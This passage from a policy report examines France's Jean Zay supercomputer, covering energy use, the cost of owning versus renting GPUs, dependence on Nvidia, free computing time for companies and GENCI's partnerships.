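One objection to stopping at this scale is that a method for explaining a model with 24 billion parameters may fail on one many times larger, and safety matters most in the largest models. Public researchers can reduce this problem by studying large models whose parameters companies have published, because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 0.8 terabytes in its usual 16-bit form, and Dalia has 13 terabytes of memory. But researchers cannot retrain such a model with different data to find out what caused a particular behaviour, or examine the inside of a model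 whose parameters a company has not published.

Meeting the demand from scientists would also be much cheaper than trying to keep up with the companies. If requests really were five times what the H100s could supply, satisfying them all would take about 7,300 H100s, less than half the number Meta used for one model in 2024. The last extension cost 45 million euros, with 40 million from France 2030 and 5 million from GENCI. Four more extensions at that price would cost 180 million, about a third of the budget for Alice Recoque, though this leaves out the buildings, the electricity and the engineers. Requests would probably grow again, as they have after every extension so far. Still, a government could come close to meeting its scientists' demand for a sum it has already shown it can spend.

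### Smaller models and lower energy use

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker argue against building ever larger models. They argue that the computing power AI requires grows faster than its performance, and that many useful problems do not need a large model. They say a field that rewards size neglects those problems, harms the environment and gives control to the few organisations that can afford the equipment. The paper does not discuss Jean Zay, but its argument would suggest that the state should spend its next 40 million euros on better methods before buying more chips.

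Some of the machine's users hold similar views. Nathanaël Schaeffer, who simulates the flow of liquid metal in the Earth's core on GENCI's machines, said that more raw computing power "will not be enough". His simulations have to calculate countless small eddies of little scientific interest to get the large movements right. If he could represent the effect of the eddies without calculating each one, he would get better models for less electricity. Better software has already helped weather researchers in Toulouse, whose adapted program runs about six times as fast on Adastra's GPUs and uses half the energy.

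Jean Zay is not especially wasteful for a supercomputer. In a 2022 study of BLOOM's carbon footprint, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat calculated that training the model on Jean Zay used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, about 2 per cent of the machine's annual consumption at the time. This emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 50 tonnes including equipment manufacture and idle power. The figure is low for a model of that size mainly because most French electricity is nuclear. The same work would emit much more on a grid that burns coal or gas.

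Greater efficiency has not reduced the machine's total electricity consumption, though. The Cour des comptes found that the H100 extension nearly tripled the computing Jean Zay delivers per unit of electricity, after subtracting the waste heat that now warms the equivalent of 1,500 homes. Over the same period, its consumption rose from 19 to an estimated 24 gigawatt-hours a year, at a cost to the CNRS of about 3.4 million euros. Researchers used the gain to compute more, as they might with the frugal models Petit wanted. Reducing consumption requires limiting the machine's size or electricity use, as well as improving the software.

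Small models can also need a lot of computing power to train, because developers often make up for their size by training them on much more text. The software company Linagora develops language models that can run on an ordinary local computer, which saves energy every time someone uses one. But when GENCI looked for unusually large requests to test a new type of allocation, of several hundred thousand GPU hours within two or three months, it chose a Linagora project to train three models with 1 to 15 billion parameters.

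The case for restraint is therefore stronger against a race with the companies than against the present machine. The expert committees could also respond to the queue more cheaply than by buying chips if they asked each applicant for a large allocation to show that a smaller model would not do. The Cour des comptes similarly recommended steering AI users towards the most economical system that meets their needs. Until someone tries this on Jean Zay, nobody can tell how much of the excess demand comes from models that are larger than their task requires.

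## Who should own the machines and who should use them

A government can give scientists computing power by buying chips, renting time from cloud companies, supporting private European firms that build their own capacity, or sharing machines with other European countries. Jean Zay is a nearly pure case of public ownership, with free use for open research.

### Public, rented, private and European machines

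The main argument for public ownership is control. Michaël Krajecki, who became head of GENCI in February 2026, said in GENCI's report on 2025 that its next strategic plan would strengthen its role as the public operator in charge of large-scale computing. On a machine the state owns, scientific committees can give time to astronomers who could not outbid a bank, and a doctoral student can test an idea without first raising money.

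Renting would spare the state from owning chips that age quickly. GENCI ordered its H100s in March 2024. By late 2025 it also had Blackwell chips, which by its own account train models 2.5 times as fast. A renter can switch to newer chips when a contract ends, whereas GENCI still has V100s from 2019. One of its shareholders wrote that it was time to prepare to replace them, although the budget was very uncertain. Renting can also be quicker, since most users waited sixteen months for the H100s after Macron announced them.

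The French cloud company Scaleway supports a limited version of this. Its chief executive, Damien Lucas, said in June 2025 that some customers had done their early research with GENCI's help before coming to Scaleway for commercial work. He presented renting machines as the next step after using public ones, not as a replacement for them.

Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI developer Mistral, told a committee of inquiry on 12 May 2026 that governments should concentrate their orders on European AI firms instead of handing out subsidies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). With customers secured for years, he argued, these firms could borrow, build data centres and put the profits into research. He considered this urgent because France has about nine gigawatts of spare electricity, and he expected American companies with more capital to take much of it within two years.

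Mistral already builds on a scale that GENCI cannot match. Mensch said it owned the largest computing cluster in France and often built sites of 40 megawatts. At his figure of two kilowatts per GPU, one such site would hold about 20,000 GPUs, nearly fourteen times the number of H100s in Jean Zay. But he has an obvious interest in public orders, which he put at about 20 per cent of Mistral's revenue. Private capacity also helps public science only if someone pays for researchers to use it. The deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin asked him how much research would take place at Campus IA, a huge data centre planned near Paris in which Mistral has a small stake. Mensch did not know, but he was certain that part of the revenue would go to public research.

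European countries can also pool their money, as they have for the exascale machine Alice Recoque. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, is paying half of its 554 million euro cost, according to GENCI's *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France* (2025). A consortium of France, the Netherlands and Greece is paying the rest. French scientists will get a machine that GENCI could hardly have afforded alone, but they will have to share it. Krajecki named balancing national and European strategy as GENCI's first challenge for 2026. Joint purchasing is also slow. EuroHPC opened the tender in September 2024 and announced the supplier fourteen months later. In June 2026 GENCI expected installation to begin in the last quarter of the year and full service at the end of 2027, more than three years after the tender opened.

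AI Factory France is mainly a service that offers computing time on GENCI's existing machines and will later offer it on Alice Recoque too. EuroHPC selected the project in March 2025, and GENCI and Inria launched it late that year with 30 million euros for three years. In June 2026 the project's web portal was still on GENCI's list of tasks for the year.

### What an hour costs

GENCI received 40 million euros for the H100 extension, according to HPCwire (2024), and the purchase included 1,456 GPUs and a new storage system. If the GPUs last five years and are in use 80 per cent of the time, they will supply 51 million GPU hours. The table divides the cost by that number and adds further expenses line by line.

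| Costs included | Total over five years | Per GPU hour |
|---|---|---|
| France 2030 grant | €40 million | €0.78 |
| Plus GENCI's own contribution of €5 million | €45 million | €0.88 |
| Plus electricity at €3.4 million a year | €62 million | €1.22 |
| Plus €10 million for support staff | €72 million | €1.41 |

The electricity figure covers all of Jean Zay, so it is too high for the H100s alone, but the total leaves out the building and the permanent staff of IDRIS. HPCwire doesn't make clear whether the 40 million euros includes the 10 million for support staff.

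Mensch told deputies that, as an order of magnitude, 10,000 euros a year rents half a GPU, which works out at about 2.28 euros per GPU hour. Owning at 1.41 euros would be almost 40 per cent cheaper. It would still be cheaper as long as the H100s were busy at least half the time, or if they lasted only three years at 80 per cent use.

However, Mensch did not say which chip he meant, and two kilowatts per GPU suggests one more powerful than the H100. If it was a Blackwell chip, 2.28 euros would buy as much training as two and a half hours on an H100. That is about 0.91 euros per H100 hour, well below the full cost of Jean Zay. This does not prove GENCI should have rented, because it could not have rented Blackwell chips in early 2024. A fair test would compare the purchase with the price of a long H100 contract signed at that time.

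The calculation shows that owning the chips makes sense only if they stay busy for years, which Jean Zay's queue makes likely. Renting is better for short peaks, such as a project that needs a thousand GPUs for three weeks, because the state would otherwise buy chips that sat idle for the rest of the year.

### What public ownership protects

Public ownership makes researchers less dependent on cloud companies, which can raise their prices, change their terms or give scarce capacity to customers who pay more. LeMagIT's *Oracle AI World 2026* (2026) reported in late October that computing time was apparently starting to run short at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Mensch warned the committee that a foreign supplier could refuse access altogether, and his colleague Audrey Herblin-Stoop raised the issue of American law's reach over data held by American-controlled companies. The state avoids most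 of these risks by owning a machine that the CNRS runs, since its H100s would keep working until they wore out even if Nvidia stopped selling to France.

France could not replace Nvidia's chips, though, and it also depends on the company's software and expertise. Dalia runs on Nvidia's management software, and GENCI says Nvidia's engineers played a decisive part in setting it up. Linagora planned to train a model on Dalia using a 4-bit number format that only this generation of chips supports. Every project that relies on such a feature makes it harder to change supplier.

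GENCI has begun to spread the risk by adding a second GPU supplier. Adastra uses GPUs from AMD, and Alice Recoque will too, but AMD is also American. Alice Recoque will have a separate section with European processors designed by SiPearl, but these are CPUs for conventional computing.

Europe's attempts to go further have been slow. The EUPEX project had 40.8 million euros over four years to build a pilot system around an earlier SiPearl processor. The processor was so late that the partners gave up on integrating GPUs and shifted their effort to software, which they now develop on Nvidia hardware. CAMELIA, a French research programme on AI chips, started in early 2026 and will last about six years, so GENCI cannot count on its results when it next replaces Jean Zay's chips.

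France has more control over assembly. Bull, the new name for Eviden's supercomputer business, opened a new production building in Angers in October 2026. Boero (2026), in *"On ne pouvait pas décaler", comment Bull a reconstruit son usine*, called the plant the only supercomputer factory in Europe and reported that the 80-million-euro project would double its capacity and open it to the manufacturer Foxconn. But Leroy (2026) reported in *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l'IA de demain* that the plant's business also includes AI servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so the factory can become more dependent on Nvidia as it grows.

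Mensch had a more demanding idea of sovereignty. He accepted that Europe cannot compete in AI without foreign suppliers, but argued that it needs leverage over them, which it gains by making and exporting part of the technology itself. Jean Zay provides little of that leverage directly, because GENCI is a small customer by Nvidia's standards and gives its computing time away. Jean Zay contributes indirectly, through the researchers and companies that learn to build models on it.

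### Free time for companies

Companies ran 12 per cent of GENCI's AI projects in 2025 and used 21 per cent of the hours. Their share of the hours was larger because they ran a disproportionate share of the big projects. Between March and early October 2025, they ran 28 of the 81 AI projects with regular access, but only 81 of the 592 with dynamic access.

GENCI's claim that companies used 70 per cent of the hours on the H100s, or about 630,000 a year, conflicts with both LightOn's reported use and the hours that went to DynaRepo, a project on molecular movement. The claim would leave 270,000 hours a year for all academic users, but DynaRepo alone had 404,000, some of which it may have used in 2024.

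The percentage is no more plausible if the number of hours is wrong. Seventy per cent of a partition that was busy 80 per cent of the time would be about 7 million H100 hours. An H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100 at double precision, so that equals 57 million V100 hours, nearly half of all the GPU time GENCI granted in 2025. Companies' overall share could not then have been as low as 21 per cent.

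GENCI's 70 per cent figure may refer only to its new "strategic allocations", the short, very large awards that it tested on six projects in 2025. Linagora and the speech-technology company pyannoteAI each ran one of the six, and both appear in the brief list that GENCI gives beside the figure. This is only a guess, and 21 per cent is the safer estimate of what companies use.

PyannoteAI is also a good example of why companies should get free computing time. It grew out of ten years of research at the CNRS and other laboratories on software that works out who is speaking, and when, in a recording. Users have downloaded its open-source library more than a billion times, and the government is building its models into the state's videoconferencing tool. Hervé Bredin, one of the founders, said that intensive computing was "a necessary condition" for the company and not just a way to go faster.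 Young firms like this often cannot pay for large experiments, and in return for the free computing time, the public gets published research and sometimes free software.

The objection is that companies take computing time from academics who have no other source of it. Thales, Renault and Valeo, all on GENCI's list of industrial users, can afford to rent. The subsidy can also be large. LightOn's 800,000 hours were worth 1.1 million euros at the full cost calculated above, or 1.8 million at Mensch's rental price. LightOn has been listed on the stock exchange since late 2024 and has built the model it trained on Jean Zay into its commercial platform.

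The condition of open research does not fully answer this, because a company has to publish at least one paper but can keep the model. Strategic allocations weaken the link with science further, because GENCI reserves them for projects that can strengthen national sovereignty, and a company could meet that test while adding little to public knowledge.

GENCI could reasonably keep computing time free for academics and young companies and charge large or listed companies what the hours cost. It could also ask firms that receive very large allocations to release their models. The company Dragon LLM, which used Jean Zay to adapt five language models to finance, has already published them under licences that allow free use for research. A stricter rule would probably drive away some firms, but others would quickly take their place because requests exceed capacity.

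### The partnership with Scaleway

In June 2025 GENCI, the CNRS and Scaleway announced a partnership to connect public and rented machines. They wanted to make Jean Zay compatible with Scaleway's clusters so that users could move work between the two. They also wanted to use Scaleway's GPUs when the public ones were full, and planned a joint laboratory to make AI computing more efficient and reduce its carbon footprint.

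This would combine the strengths of owning and renting. The state would own enough chips for steady demand and rent more for the peaks. A company could do open research on Jean Zay and then pay Scaleway to run its product. By October 2025 a start-up that develops AI for breast cancer had become GENCI's first user to work this way. But the partners announced no price and did not say who would pay for the rented chips. If GENCI paid, it would need a budget for rent as well as for machines. If researchers had to pay, the rented chips would help only those with grants, and most of the queue would remain.

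CLUSSTER, an earlier project, shows how such a plan can fail. Eviden led it from 2023 to the end of 2025 with public money, and it built a single portal for public and private machines. The partners developed and tested the portal's connection to GENCI's application website. GENCI then announced that the portal would not open in 2026, because none of the private partners wanted to market it. The software was ready, but no company expected to earn enough from it. The agreement with Scaleway is more likely to succeed commercially, because Scaleway already sells GPU time and gains customers when start-ups outgrow Jean Zay.

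### Dauxois on computing

Thierry Dauxois, Petit's successor, has said little about public machines since he took over the CNRS in June 2026. In *Thierry Dauxois*, a CNRS interview about his first hundred days, he used computing as an example of France's dependence on foreign technology. He said France supports Mistral, but asked whether the company could grow without servers as good as its competitors'. He did not mention Jean Zay, which the CNRS runs.

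Petit hoped that CNRS research on spintronics, which uses the spin of electrons as well as their charge, would lead to electronics that need less energy and help France regain autonomy over microchips. This would address the dependence on foreign chips that remains even when the machines are publicly owned. But he expected basic research of this kind to take twenty or thirty years to change daily life, and GENCI has to replace its oldest chips much sooner.

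At his hearing before the Assemblée nationale a week before his appointment, Dauxois listed AI first among six decisive fields for the CNRS and called a scientist who uses it an "augmented researcher". He also criticised AI's heavy use of energy. He did not ask for a new machine, and he had little money for one. He told the deputies that the CNRS's uncommitted reserves had disappeared within 24 months.
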